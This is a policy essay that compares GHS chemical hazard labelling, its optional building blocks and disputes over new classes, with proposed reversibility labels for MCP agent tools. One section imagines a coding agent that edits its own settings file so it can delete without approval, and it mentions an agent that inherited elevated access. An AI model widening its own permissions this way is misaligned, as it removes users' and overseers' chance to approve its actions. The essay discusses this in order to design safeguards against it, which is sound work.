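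The findings also come from one simulated office and one style of attack. All 94 harmful episodes came from GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model. The other three models took no harmful actions, either with no defence or with the one defence tested on them. Grades would also differ in other environments. Adding text to a file counts as irreversible in AgentDojo because its drive keeps no old versions, and Owiredu-Ashley notes that the table of effects has to be rebuilt for each environment.

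### Ways to check a label

A public registry could list each tool's classification and the evidence for it. ECHA's inventory contains a huge number of classifications but hardly any of the reasons for them. Japan and New Zealand publish the sources behind many of theirs, which is how Susa-Anderson could trace a disagreement to a mouse study. An entry for `delete_file` might give the tool's version, the storage settings, the test someone ran and the result. Another developer who disagreed with the classification could then repeat the test.

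Conformance tests would produce that evidence. A script could create a file on a disposable account, delete it through the tool and try to restore it. Developers could run it with every release, which would catch many honest mistakes with little effort. The script should also cover awkward cases, such as a colleague editing the file before it is restored. But passing a test shows only that the tool behaved well on that occasion. A dishonest operator who runs the tool on their own server can change it afterwards, or make it behave differently when it detects a test.

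In a signed declaration, the developer attaches a cryptographic signature to the label and the version it describes. The client can use the signature to check who made the claim and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it is true. The signature also prevents the developer from later denying having made the claim, which is a precondition for holding anyone responsible.

Audits show how well the other measures work. In a recent EU project, inspectors in 18 countries examined 1,597 hazardous mixtures and found that companies had not reported 19% of them to poison centres, although the law requires it (Indian Chemical News, *One in 5 hazardous mixtures not reported to Poison Centres*, 2026). Regulators now know how often companies fail to comply. An audit of a few hundred randomly chosen MCP tools would provide the error rate missing from the debate over hints. A university or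 a security company could do this as a modest project.

Liability would give developers the strongest reason to be accurate, but it is the hardest remedy to apply. Volunteers write many free tools, and some would stop labelling or publishing them if a mistake could cost them their savings. The worst-case default gives them a way to avoid that risk, because a developer who leaves a field blank has promised nothing and could be free of liability for the label. A company that signs a claim that its deletions are recoverable would be liable if they aren't. An anonymous developer couldn't be held liable, but a client can treat an unsigned label as blank.

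These remedies work best together, but not every tool needs all of them. The EU uses its expert committee only for the most serious hazards and lets suppliers classify the rest. Agent vendors could pay for independent review of the most widely used tools that move money, send messages or delete data. For other tools, they could accept signed self-classification with automated tests. The reviewers would need to work much faster than the EU's, which took three years to classify titanium dioxide. A tool may change several times over that period, so the automated tests should run again after each update to a reviewed tool, and the tool should lose its milder class until it passes.

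## Building blocks: adopting part of a shared system

Two vendors can use the same criteria, test their tools honestly and still publish different labels if one labels only deletions and payments while the other also labels disclosures. Governments can likewise treat the GHS's hazard classes and categories as building blocks and adopt only some of them, within limits that keep the adopted blocks comparable.

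### What an adopter may leave out

The United Nations text sets the limits in paragraph 1.1.3.1.5:

1. An adopter may choose which hazard classes to apply.
2. Within a class, it may leave out categories. If it adopts a category, it should also adopt every more severe one, so it always keeps Category 1, and the categories it keeps form an unbroken run.
3. It should not alter the cut-offs or concentration limits of the categories it adopts.
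4. It may merge neighbouring sub-categories, such as 1A and 1B for carcinogens, if it keeps the original names ("Category 1" or "1A/B"). It should not merge whole categories if that means renumbering the rest.

A few categories can stand alone, outside the order of severity. One covers temporary effects on an organ, and another covers harm to babies through breast milk. The rules use the word "should" because they are guidance. The text encourages countries to settle eventually on one set of categories for each sector, such as transport or the workplace.

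Acute toxicity shows why the categories a country adopts have to form an unbroken run. Suppose a country adopted Categories 1, 3 and 4 but skipped Category 2. A poison with an oral LD50 of 20 mg/kg would carry no warning, while a weaker one at 250 mg/kg would carry a skull and crossbones. A buyer who saw no warning could not tell whether the product was nearly harmless or deadly. If the run is unbroken, a product without a warning can be no more toxic than the milder categories the country left out.

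Renumbering causes a different problem. If a country merged Categories 1 and 2 and renumbered the rest, its "Category 2" would be everyone else's Category 3, and the label would not show the difference.

### What countries left out

Little Pro (2016), writing on a chemical compliance website, compared the blocks that four large markets had adopted by August 2016. The markets agreed on most of the blocks, and the table shows the main differences.

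| Block | EU | US workplaces | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable liquids, Category 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acute toxicity, Category 5 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Skin irritation, Category 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Acute aquatic hazard, Category 1 | Yes | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Acute aquatic hazard, Categories 2 and 3 | No | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Chronic aquatic hazard, Categories 1 to 4 | Yes | Not required | Yes | Yes |

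As of July 2026, OSHA's workplace rule in the United States covered physical and health hazards but still did not cover environmental ones, and its scale for swallowed poisons still stopped at Category 4.

A broader survey, *Overview of GHS implementations 2019* (2020), covers 79 countries and regions. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, found GHS rules in force in 23 of them. Singapore leaves out Category 4 flammable liquids, except diesel. Australia leaves out every environmental class. It also has its own category for combustible liquids with flash points up to 150 °C, although Category 4 in the UN text ends at 93 °C. Mexico adopted every block but doesn't require environmental hazards on the label.

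Some governments choose their blocks to match a trading partner's. Malaysia uses the same ones as the EU. New Zealand had adopted nearly all of the categories, but at the time of the survey its regulator was proposing to drop Category 5 for acute toxicity and the mildest categories for skin irritation and aspiration (harm from liquid entering the lungs), all of which the EU omits.

Regulators also disagree about sub-categories. APEC (2019), the Asia-Pacific trade forum, asked its members whether a single Category 1 for substances that cause allergies was better than separate sub-categories 1A and 1B, and received 15 responses from 11 economies. Supporters of a single category said that suppliers often lack the data to choose between 1A and 1B, and that the label is the same either way. Supporters of the split said it was more precise. Respondents gave the most arguments for letting suppliers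 use either approach, including that a company with good data could then claim the milder sub-category.

The same survey found that some economies classify a mixture once it contains 0.1% of one of these substances, and others only from 1%. A cleaner with 0.5% would therefore need an allergy warning in one economy and not in another, even though both had adopted the class.

### A law and a voluntary guideline

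*A Comparison of Mandatory and Voluntary Approaches* (Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues, 2011) examines how the EU and the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the GHS. The EU wrote it into binding law in 2008. The WHO cannot make law, so in 2009 it revised its voluntary classification of pesticides to fit the GHS cut-offs. The voluntary scheme still matters because countries such as Malaysia had based their pesticide rules on earlier versions of it.

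The EU left out seven categories, all among the least severe in their classes, and Ta and colleagues considered the EU's differences from the UN text acceptable. They found the WHO scheme, which kept its own class names, more problematic.

| Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | GHS category | WHO class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 1 | Ia, extremely hazardous |
| Over 5, up to 50 | 2 | Ib, highly hazardous |
| Over 50, up to 300 | 3 | II, moderately hazardous |
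| Over 300, up to 2,000 | 4 | II, moderately hazardous |
| Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 5 | III, slightly hazardous |

Class II combines two categories that need different labels. Category 3 labels carry the word "Danger" and a skull and crossbones, while Category 4 labels carry "Warning" and an exclamation mark. A country that knows only that a pesticide is in Class II can't tell which label to require. If it used one label for the whole class, it would overstate the danger of the weaker poisons with the skull or understate the danger of the stronger ones with the exclamation mark.

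The WHO classes also mix short-term poisoning with long-term harm. Captafol, a fungicide, has an LD50 of 5,000 mg/kg, which would normally put it in Class III, the mildest class. The WHO listed it in Class Ia, the most severe, because it causes cancer in rats and mice. But a supplier who calculates the class of a mixture uses only the LD50 values. If a supplier blends 80% captafol with 20% diniconazole, a more acutely toxic fungicide with an LD50 of 639 mg/kg, the additivity formula gives about 2,100 mg/kg, and the product moves from Class Ia to Class III.

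Keeping each hazard in its own class avoids this. A country can then leave out the cancer class without changing what its poisoning grades mean.

### One product, two labels

A manufacturer ships identical drums of a hypothetical degreaser to the United States and the EU. The degreaser has a flash point of 80 °C and an oral LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg. It is also toxic to fish, with lasting effects that put it in Category 2 for chronic aquatic hazard. The table also includes China, which had adopted all the relevant blocks.

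| Property | US workplace label | EU label | Chinese label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash point of 80 °C | Combustible liquid | Nothing | Combustible liquid |
| Oral LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg | Nothing | Nothing | May be harmful if swallowed |
| Chronic aquatic hazard | Nothing | Toxic to aquatic life with long lasting effects | Toxic to aquatic life with long lasting effects |
| Signal word | Warning | None | Warning |

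The American and European labels have no hazard statement in common, although both governments follow the GHS and neither disputes the test results. Only the American label warns workers that the liquid can burn, and only the European label tells them to keep it out of the drain.

The drum may carry conflicting signs even within the United States. Dukeshire notes in *World-wide GHS implementation and its non-harmonized aspects* that American transport rules class some substances as marine pollutants although their workplace labels show no environmental hazard.

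Ta and colleagues compared the EU's classification of captafol with the one on Japan's advisory list, and the two differ for more than one reason. Both classify it as a presumed carcinogen and a cause of skin allergies. Japan adds six more hazards, including eye irritation, genetic damage and Category 5 acute toxicity. Only the Category 5 entry is missing from the EU classification because the EU didn't adopt that building block. The EU has categories for the other five, and Ta and colleagues attribute the longer Japanese list to the sources that Japan consulted. A reader of the EU entry can't tell whether experts assessed captafol for eye irritation and found none or didn't assess it.

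### Are optional blocks worth the trouble?

Some governments could not have adopted the GHS without optional blocks. OSHA regulates workplaces and, under its rule, does not enforce four sections of the data sheet, including the one on ecology, because they are outside its jurisdiction. If the GHS had been all-or-nothing, Congress would have had to give some agency new powers before American workers got better labels, and transport authorities would have had to adopt cancer warnings they had little use for. Late adoption also costs money. Ta and colleagues cite a 2006 study for the European Commission that put the EU's losses at roughly €224 million in exports and €184 million in imports.

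Partial adoption also saves work for traders. Ta and colleagues point out that an importer whose country uses GHS criteria can translate and relabel a foreign product, while an importer whose country doesn't must classify it again from the data. The degreaser's manufacturer can reuse the flash point, the LD50 and the aquatic category, and look up which of them each label needs.

Differences in adoption still raise costs for exporters. APEC (2016) told ministers that these differences imposed "substantial unnecessary transaction costs". At a workshop that August, experts from 13 economies ranked the choice of building blocks first among the causes, ahead of mixture cut-offs and differing editions of the GHS. APEC's *Project Summary Report Capacity Building on GHS Implementation Convergence Practices* (2024) was still proposing a roadmap for bringing the rules together.

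A ban on optional blocks would remove only part of that cost. Dukeshire says manufacturers generally need a separate data sheet for each country, for reasons that include languages, trade-secret rules, and the local address and emergency number that most countries require. None of these depends on which blocks a country has adopted.

The disadvantage for readers is harder to measure and probably more important. When a label has no warning, the hazard that could still be present depends on what the adopter left out. In the EU, the uncertainty is tolerable, because a liquid without a poison warning may still have an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg, but not one of 30 unless someone made a mistake or had no data. There is no such limit for environmental hazards in the US, which omits them, so a chemical in the most severe aquatic category can have the same workplace label as one that is harmless to fish.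 OSHA has a catch-all class for hazards that its criteria miss, but it excludes effects that fall in a GHS category OSHA chose not to adopt.

Readers could cope with either kind of omission if they knew about it, but that information is hard to find. Cefic relied on a network of experts to compile its list and could not guarantee that it was fully accurate. Its entry for the Philippines, where GHS rules had applied since 2015, describes the building blocks as "most likely aligned with EU". In *Barriers to GHS Implementation*, O'Donnell (2025) counted 62 countries that had implemented the GHS, 13 that were in the process of doing so and 118 for which there was no information, based on UN data last updated in 2023. The chemical industry survey she presented had to ask governments which blocks they had adopted.

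### Three vendors and one scale

Agent vendors would want the same freedom. A company that makes only a file tool has little use for a class about payments, and a small developer may not have time to apply all five grades of the Reversibility Classes, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Under the UN rules, the developer could adopt only some of these grades, but they would have to form an unbroken run starting at R4, because the numbers run the opposite way from GHS categories.

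Suppose three vendors each adopt part of the scale. Alder uses R3 and R4 and leaves its other tools unlabelled. Birch uses every grade except R2. Cedar merges R1 and R2 into one grade and renumbers, so its scale runs from R0 to R3.

| Action | Full scale | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a mailbox | R0 | No label | R0 | R0 |
| Editing a private file with version history | R1 | No label | R1 | R1 |
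| Creating a database table | R2 | No label | R1 or R3 | R1 |
| Removing a colleague's access to a folder | R3 | R3 | R3 | R2 |
| Deleting a file without version history | R4 | R4 | R4 | R3 |

Alder follows the UN rules. Its R3 and R4 have the same meaning as everywhere else, and a tool that it has assessed and left unlabelled can be no worse than R2. But to infer that limit, a client has to know that Alder uses only those two grades and that it assessed the tool. Otherwise the client has to treat the tool as R4, the default that Waghmare and Sufi recommend for unclassified tools.

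Birch violates the rule on unbroken runs. It has no grade for a tool that creates a database table, so it has to round up to R3 or down to R1. Rounding up prompts the user unnecessarily. Rounding down is worse, because a client may then let the agent act without asking, even though undoing the change could leave something behind. Unless Birch publishes its rounding rule, a client should treat every R1 from Birch as a possible R2.

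This gap already exists in practice, because no combination of MCP hints converts to R2. Waghmare and Sufi's registry has 13 R2 tools with comparable hints, and the conversion graded none of them R2.

Cedar's labels are the most dangerous because they look normal. A client that uses the full scale would interpret Cedar's R2 as "compensable" and might let the agent remove a colleague's access under a pre-approved budget, when it should ask every time. Cedar's own client uses the private numbering correctly, so Cedar's testers would have no reason to notice the problem. An outside client cannot rely on any Cedar label above R0. The absence of R4 tools from a large catalogue might indicate that the numbering is different, but a small catalogue might have none anyway.

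Cedar could fix this by keeping the original names, as regulators do with "1A/B". Clients would treat a merged grade called "R1/2" as R2, and permanent deletion would stay in R4. The merger would still cause some extra prompts, but nobody would mistake one grade for another.

### Mild grades matter more for agents

The UN rules allow Alder's choice, but it would serve users badly. A missing Category 5 label matters little to a chemical buyer, who needs no permission to open an unlabelled bottle. A cautious client, however, has to ask the user before it runs an unlabelled tool, and a mild grade would let it skip that prompt.

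If the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels were all Alder's, Alder would label 154 of them and leave 382 blank. Of those 382, 364 are in R0 or R1, where a client could normally let the agent proceed, and 18 are in R2. Even with access to Alder's rules, the client couldn't distinguish the two groups, so it would have to treat all 382 as R2.

An agent taxonomy should therefore require vendors to mark R0 as well as R4. The run of hazard grades would remain unbroken, because R0 means that the tool was found to have no effect and isn't a hazard grade. Chemical labels have no equivalent mark, so the label on a bottle of distilled water doesn't show that someone assessed it and found no hazard.

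### A published coverage statement

Most agent tools may have no label. The 2026 study *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* sampled servers from the official MCP registry.

The study found no safety hints on 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%). In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe the hints as widely used among 98,291 tools on remote servers, so the share of tools without hints probably depends on the choice of servers.

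Of the 194 servers in the random sample that offered any tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had no hints at all. A missing hint therefore shows that the developer didn't use hints, but reveals almost nothing about the individual tool. A single statement for the whole server could record the same information.

MCP's defaults treat a tool that nobody has examined the same as one whose developer checked it and found that it writes data.

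Two chemical rules are partial precedents for showing readers where evidence is missing. OSHA requires whoever prepares a safety data sheet to mark any sub-heading for which they found no relevant information, instead of leaving it empty. Suppliers of mixtures must state what percentage of the ingredients has unknown toxicity.

A coverage statement would do this for a vendor's whole set of tools. It would name the taxonomy, the hazard classes and grades the vendor uses, and the tools and versions the vendor has assessed. Alder's might read: "Reversibility: R3 and R4 used. 37 of 40 tools assessed at version 2.1. Disclosure: not covered." A list would then give one of five results for each tool.

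| Result for reversibility | Meaning | What a cautious client assumes |
|---|---|---|
| R3 or R4 | The tool meets the criterion for that grade | That grade |
| Assessed, no hazard | The tool changes nothing outside the agent | R0 |
| Assessed, below R3 | The tool is milder than the grades Alder uses | R2 |
| Assessed, evidence insufficient | Someone tried to grade the tool and couldn't | R4 |
| Not assessed | Nobody has graded the tool | R4 |

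A client treats the last two results alike, but they require different work. Someone can start assessing an unassessed tool with the published criteria, but if the evidence is insufficient, only the tool's developer may be able to supply what is missing. For example, Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer put two Stripe tools, for setting up recipients and converting currency, on hold because he could not find out enough about how they worked.

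Each hazard class needs its own entry, because a vendor may have checked one property of a tool and ignored another. An entry that said "assessed, no hazard" without naming the hazard would be misleading. Trofimov and Novikov list five properties that affect whether software can recover from a failed task, including whether someone can reverse an action and whether repeating it is harmless. They argue that no single scale of reversibility can replace these five properties.

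A vendor could lie in a coverage statement, so clients would need the same evidence for "assessed, no hazard" as for a read-only hint. They would need no evidence for "not assessed", since a vendor gains nothing by claiming it falsely. A client could therefore use even an anonymous developer's statement, if only to identify tools it should not trust.

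## Disputes over new hazard classes

A vendor can declare a hazard "not covered" only if the taxonomy has a class for it. Regulators have responded differently to chemical hazards that the GHS had no class for. The EU added its own classes, the United States kept a catch-all, and UN members negotiated an addition to the GHS for global warming.

### The EU's added classes

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) added hazard classes for two groups of chemicals before the UN had agreed on classes for either. The first group, endocrine disruptors, causes harm by altering the hormone system. The second group breaks down very slowly and either builds up in living things or spreads through water.

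The Commission linked endocrine disruption to birth defects, cancer, diabetes and obesity. It wanted one binding way to identify these chemicals across all EU law, building on its existing criteria for pesticides and biocides. Its main reason for adding classes for persistent chemicals was that exposure is hard to reverse. Concentrations in the environment don't readily fall when emissions do, and some mobile chemicals get through even the most advanced drinking-water treatment.

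The class for chemicals that persist and build up in living things has numerical cutoffs. A chemical with a half-life of 90 days in seawater and a concentration in fish 3,000 times that in the surrounding water counts as persistent (over 60 days) and bioaccumulative (over 2,000 times), but not as very bioaccumulative (over 5,000 times). It therefore belongs in the class only if it is also toxic, for example if the highest concentration with no long-term effect on aquatic life is below 0.01 mg/l.

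To classify a chemical as an endocrine disruptor, a classifier needs evidence that it acts on the hormone system, that it harms an intact organism or its offspring, and that a "biologically plausible link" connects the two. There is no numerical threshold. Known and presumed disruptors go in Category 1 and suspected ones in Category 2.

The Commission did limit how far its labels departed from those used elsewhere. The new hazard statements have codes that begin with EUH, such as EUH380 ("May cause endocrine disruption in humans"), to distinguish them from the UN's H codes. The new classes also have no pictogram until the UN agrees on one.

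Companies had between two and five years to comply:

| | New to the EU market | Already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | 1 May 2025 | 1 November 2026 |
| Mixtures | 1 May 2026 | 1 May 2028 |

The deadline for existing substances also affected companies' registration files. *New CLP Hazard Classes* (Palermo, 2026) reports that ECHA planned to stop accepting the default entry "hazard class not assessed" after the transition. A company that decides a substance doesn't meet the criteria should give its reasons, so that this finding is no longer confused with a missing assessment.

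### Industry's objections

Cefic, the European industry association, said that adding classes to EU law before amending the GHS was "like putting the cart before the horse". Its global counterpart, ICCA (2022), urged governments to always take such proposals to the UN sub-committee first, and predicted that EU rules would differ from everyone else's for a substantial period. If the UN later chose different criteria, companies might have to relabel the same products twice.

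AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, also objected to overlap. It argued that EU law classifies chemicals by the harm they do, and that its existing classes already cover the harms hormone disruption can cause. On this view, a chemical that damages fertility needs a fertility warning however it causes the damage.

In HBW Insight's *EU Reg Consultant On CLP Revisions*, Louise Witter, a British regulatory consultant, said that endocrine disruption is a mode of action, not an inherent property. She contrasted it with flammability, where one flash-point test determines the category, and doubted that laboratories could run all the tests the new classes might need. She also expected buyers to refuse any material with certain classifications, which would indirectly restrict products.

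Cefic expected formal bans as well. According to CHEManager's *CEFIC Concerned by Revision of EU CLP Regulation* (2023), it warned that the new classes would trigger automatic restrictions under other EU laws. Cefic was right that the consequences can be large. Keller and Heckman's *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances* explains that a binding classification as an endocrine disruptor can trigger restrictions on toys and medical devices. The Commission is moving over a hundred substances it has already identified as endocrine disruptors or as persistent and bioaccumulative onto the binding EU list, though it missed its June 2026 deadline.

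This objection is hard to reconcile with the one about overlap. If the existing classes already covered these chemicals, a new class would bring few new restrictions. Industry can fairly object to the restrictions, but other EU laws impose them.

### Environmental groups and the proof of causation

The environmental groups CHEM Trust, ClientEarth, EEB and HEAL accepted in their *Joint NGO comments regarding MOCS and introduction of hazard classes* (2022) that many endocrine disruptors might already carry a warning for cancer or reproductive harm. But they gave resorcinol as an example of one that would not, and they expected more such cases as scientists studied effects on the thyroid and the immune system. They also argued that nobody can set a safe dose of an endocrine disruptor with enough certainty. If they are right, how the chemical causes harm matters to the people handling it, because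 keeping exposure below a limit may not be enough to protect them.

They wanted a pictogram at once, or at least a legal deadline for one. The Commission gave them neither.

The sharpest dispute was over how certain a classifier must be that the hormonal effect causes the harm. The American Chemistry Council, the US industry association, argued that the WHO definition requires some certainty about a direct causal link. According to HBW Insight, it complained that the EU draft often used "endocrine activity" and "endocrine disruption" interchangeably. The terms differ because a chemical can act on the hormone system without harming anyone.

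The environmental groups wanted the opposite change. The draft defined a disruptor as a substance that alters the hormone system and "consequently" causes harm. They asked the Commission to delete "consequently" because the word implied more certainty than a plausible link does and could lead to lawsuits.

The Commission kept the word, but it defined the plausible link as a correlation, based on biological processes, that is consistent with existing scientific knowledge, and it let classifiers establish the link without data on the particular substance. Each side can therefore cite a sentence that supports it, and a court may eventually have to choose. An earlier draft also limited the class to substances with an "intrinsic, specific property" to cause this kind of harm. The final version covers substances that "cause or may cause" it, which avoids "intrinsic", the word at the centre of the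 titanium dioxide case.

The groups had more success with Category 2. The draft required proof of either the harm or the hormonal activity to the Category 1 standard, which they considered stricter than the rule for suspected carcinogens. The final criteria drop that requirement but still call for some evidence of all three elements. EDC-Free Europe, a coalition of campaign groups, still thought the criteria so strict that many chemicals of concern would escape classification.

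Neither side's wording would have made the criterion easy to apply. The EU and Japan already disagree about the strength of the evidence for many carcinogens, and the evidence for endocrine disruptors will probably be no easier to agree on.

### The UN's response

The UN sub-committee had the science on endocrine disrupters reviewed before considering a hazard class for them. An OECD expert group did the review under a UN mandate, according to Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA updates CLP guidance to include endocrine disruption*. OECD's *Report on the State of the Science to Address Endocrine Disrupters* covers test methods for the best-studied hormone pathways, such as oestrogen and thyroid, and for some others. The report passed on a "diversity of expert views" to the sub-committee.

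The EU and the United States then began pilot studies, planned for 2025–2026, on whether existing GHS classes already capture endocrine disruptors. HEJSupport (2026), an environmental health group that attended a working meeting in May 2026, reports that the Netherlands leads the work and that EU experts were choosing a manageable subset from more than 600 substances they had analysed while developing endocrine disruptor criteria. Where possible, they limited the number that already have a severe classification, such as for cancer. Participants from the United States, Canada and ICCA questioned this selection.

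They had a point, because the selection affects what the study can show. One well-documented disruptor that no existing class covers is enough to prove that a gap exists, and it is sensible to look for one among substances without severe classifications. But such a sample would exaggerate the size of the gap. To learn how many chemicals a new class would add, governments need a sample that includes substances that already carry warnings.

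In May the participants still described the work as an early gap analysis. The sub-committee had also lost time when a UN cash shortage postponed its December 2025 session to July 2026, according to The Compliance Center's *UN Postpones the 49th Session of the GHS* (2025). The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) lists 2–4 December as the dates of the last session of 2026. If the pilots found a gap, a paper proposing work for 2027–2028 could go to the sub-committee by the end of the year. Even then, a UN class would be unlikely before the 2029 edition, six years after the EU class.

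In November 2026 a joint UN review found that more than a decade of research had strengthened and broadened the evidence of harm from hormone-disrupting chemicals, according to WHO's *Evidence mounts that exposure to hormone-disrupting chemicals starts before birth* (2026). This makes the hazard harder to dismiss, but doesn't settle whether it needs its own class.

### A catch-all and a borrowed list

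Since 2012, the US workplace rule has had a catch-all called "hazards not otherwise classified". If a manufacturer finds evidence of a harmful effect that no class covers, it must describe the effect on the safety data sheet, though not on the label. This works for hazards nobody foresaw. But the catch-all has no categories or standard phrases, so two companies can describe the same hazard in different words, and software can't match the descriptions.

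Combustible dust is too common a hazard to leave to a catch-all. Flour, sugar, wood and many metals can explode as a fine dust in air, but the GHS had no class for this. OSHA named combustible dust separately in its 2012 rule and gave it the signal word "Warning" and a fixed statement, "May form combustible dust concentrations in air". It did not define the term then because it was working on a separate rule about dust explosions, so suppliers had no shared test for when to use this wording. Canada went further and made combustible dust a hazard class.

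The global-warming provisions went through the UN first. Austria, the EU, Finland, Germany and the UK proposed them, according to CIRS's *Proposal to Add New GHS Category*. The UN committee adopted them in December 2024, and they appeared in the 2025 edition of the GHS. They extend the old ozone class. CIRS's *The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* gives the class's new name as "hazardous to the atmospheric system".

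According to The Compliance Center's *GHS Update*, the criterion covers any product with at least 0.1% of an ingredient listed with a global warming potential in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Suppliers need no new test, because governments had already negotiated the list. But carbon dioxide and methane aren't on it, so neither gets the warning.

In August 2026 the European Commission proposed adding the UN's provisions on this hazard to EU law earlier than it normally would (Moseley 2026, *EU CLP Update*).

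All these disputes are ultimately about whether a hazard is distinct, whether anyone can measure it, and whether a label would change what people do.

| Hazard | Distinct from existing classes? | Measurable? | Would a label change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrine disruption | Partly, and the pilots are testing how far | Only with expert judgment | Yes, it can trigger restrictions |
| Persistence with build-up | Mostly, since the harm continues after emissions stop | Yes, by half-life and concentration in fish | Yes, it brings closer regulatory scrutiny |
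| Combustible dust | Yes | Not without a definition | Yes, employers can control dust and sparks |
| Global warming | Yes | Yes, by a list and a percentage | Perhaps, if users recover gas instead of venting it |

### Five proposals and five questions for MCP

The four hints in MCP raise the same problem, because they don't cover private data or secrets. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol blog listed five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features:

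- Trust and Sensitivity Annotations
- Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX
- `unsafeOutputHint`
- `secretHint`
- `trustedHint`

The trust and sensitivity proposal, from GitHub and OpenAI, goes well beyond labeling tools. A summary by SamMorrowDrums in *SEP-1862* lists marks for results that are sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious. A server could mark individual search results, and the sensitivity marks would persist across agent sessions. A client could then detect that an agent is about to send out private information, even if another agent read it. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol still listed the proposal as a draft.

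The blog suggested five questions to ask about each proposal:

1. What would a client do differently?
2. Does the label need trust to be useful?
3. Could a private field handle it instead?
4. Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools?
5. Is it a hint or a contract?

The opening question matches the chemical test of whether a label changes anything. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, had raised it about an early draft of the governance proposal, saying he couldn't see how a client would behave differently. The question about trust has no real counterpart in the chemical disputes, because chemical suppliers are legally responsible for their labels. That question seems to rule out `trustedHint`, if the name means what it suggests, because a dishonest server would set it to true.

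None of the five questions covers whether the hazard is distinct or measurable. `secretHint` might pass all five while duplicating part of the sensitivity proposal. "Sensitive" could pass without a definition, so two honest servers could mark the same payroll file differently. MCP now requires conformance tests before a change to the standard becomes final, according to Model Context Protocol. But these tests presumably check whether software handles a field correctly, which a client can do for `sensitive` even if no one agrees on what it means. Adding questions about distinctness and measurability would help.

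### Trying a label in a private field

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers attach their own data to a tool in a field called `_meta`. Each entry has a name that starts with its owner's domain, such as `com.example/my-field`, so two companies can't accidentally use the same name for different things. The MCP blog recommends that companies use this field to try out a private label in production before proposing it, so that the proposal is backed by actual use.

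A bank that runs both the tools and the client could test a label for payments within weeks. It could set the client to hold every labelled call above a set amount for approval, then count the real mistakes this stopped and the prompts it added. Chemical regulators rarely have such evidence before a new hazard class becomes law.

The trial can't show whether the wider public would understand a private label, because ordinary clients ignore fields they don't know. The EU's prefixed codes are similar in form, but the EU can require every supplier on its market to print them, whereas no single vendor can require MCP clients to display its label.

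### Testing a class: agents that widen their own permissions

Suppose a coding agent keeps hitting approval prompts while it cleans up a project. It opens the settings file that lists which commands it may run without approval and adds deletion to the list. As a file edit, this is mild, because version history keeps the old settings and nobody outside sees anything.

AmCham EU's argument against the endocrine classes would apply here too, because changing a setting harms nobody and the taxonomy already grades any deletion the agent makes later. But that grade protects the user only if the client acts on it, and this edit stops the client from asking the user for approval, which makes it a different hazard from an ordinary edit. Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes put changes to access in R3, but the edit would get that grade only if the classifier recognises that the file controls access.

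Measurement depends on how the class is defined. Under a narrow definition, the class would apply if the call added to the agent's recorded permissions, which two people could check by comparing the records before and after. The severity could be the worst grade among the calls the agent can newly make without asking, so permission to delete files without backups would rate R4. The definition should not consider whether the user asked for the change, since that doesn't affect what the agent can now do.

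A broader definition, "anything that lets the agent do more", would cover more cases but would be much harder to apply. The narrow definition does not cover an agent that finds a password in a text file, because no permission record has changed, even though the agent can now do more. It also does not cover the Amazon outage, in which the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, because Kiro made no call to get that access.

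The label would let a client that accepts all edits in the working folder stop this one and allow the rest. A company could also send labeled requests to an administrator instead of the user, who may be the person most tired of prompts.

A fixed label on the tool would not work, however, because a general file-editing tool cannot identify which file holds a particular client's permissions. The client has to assign the class at the time of the call. Where possible, a company should also put the settings where the agent cannot change them. The class would matter most for agents that manage accounts, since they need to be able to change permissions. On balance, the taxonomy should include the narrow version of the class and leave passwords that an agent finds to a separate class.

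### Moving first or waiting for agreement

A rule to wait for consensus favours those who are content with the present labels, because the labels stay in place while discussion continues. In 2022 the environmental groups complained that EU-wide criteria for endocrine disruptors were almost ten years late. Consensus came faster on global warming, but governments could borrow a finished list, which is unlikely to exist for new hazards from AI agents.

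A jurisdiction that adopts a new hazard class before others imposes costs on people who had no part in the decision. Exporters need another label, and Witter says that each big regulatory change drives some small, family-run suppliers out of business. Adopting a class first also shapes the later debate. The UN pilots draw on substances that the EU had analysed for its own criteria, which saves work but gives the EU's view of the problem an early advantage.

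The case for adopting a new hazard class early is even stronger for agent tools than for chemicals, because software labels are easier to correct. A bad class would still do damage, mainly by adding needless prompts.

A workable rule would let any vendor try a new class under its own prefix without permission. To add the class to the shared taxonomy, the proposer would have to show a real call that is graded wrongly under the existing classes, a criterion that independent testers apply with similar results, and a trial in which a client did something useful with the label. Hazards that fit no existing class could go in a catch-all with a free-text description, and several similar entries would be a reason to draft a new class.

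The rule also needs a decision deadline, say six months, so that opponents can't win by delay. If the deadline passes without agreement, the label could stay in use under its prefix, and clients that don't recognise it would keep applying their cautious defaults.

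## Revisions and version drift

A refrigerant label from 2024 has no global-warming statement because the GHS had no category for that hazard yet. A reader in 2026 could easily take the missing statement to mean that someone checked for the hazard and found none. Every revision of a taxonomy leaves older labels in circulation, and people using different editions can read the same label differently.

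### How the GHS gets a new edition

The UN sub-committee that maintains the GHS works in two-year cycles. According to García Couto (2025), in *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work, Updates (in General) and Latest Updates*, it meets in Geneva each July and December and produces a single list of amendments at the end of the second year. The new edition follows some months later. The amendments for the eleventh edition were ready in December 2024, and the UN published that edition on 12 September 2025. CIRS Group reports that the July 2026 session produced draft amendments for the twelfth, covering the boundaries of the explosives class and the advice on skin contact with chemicals that react with water.

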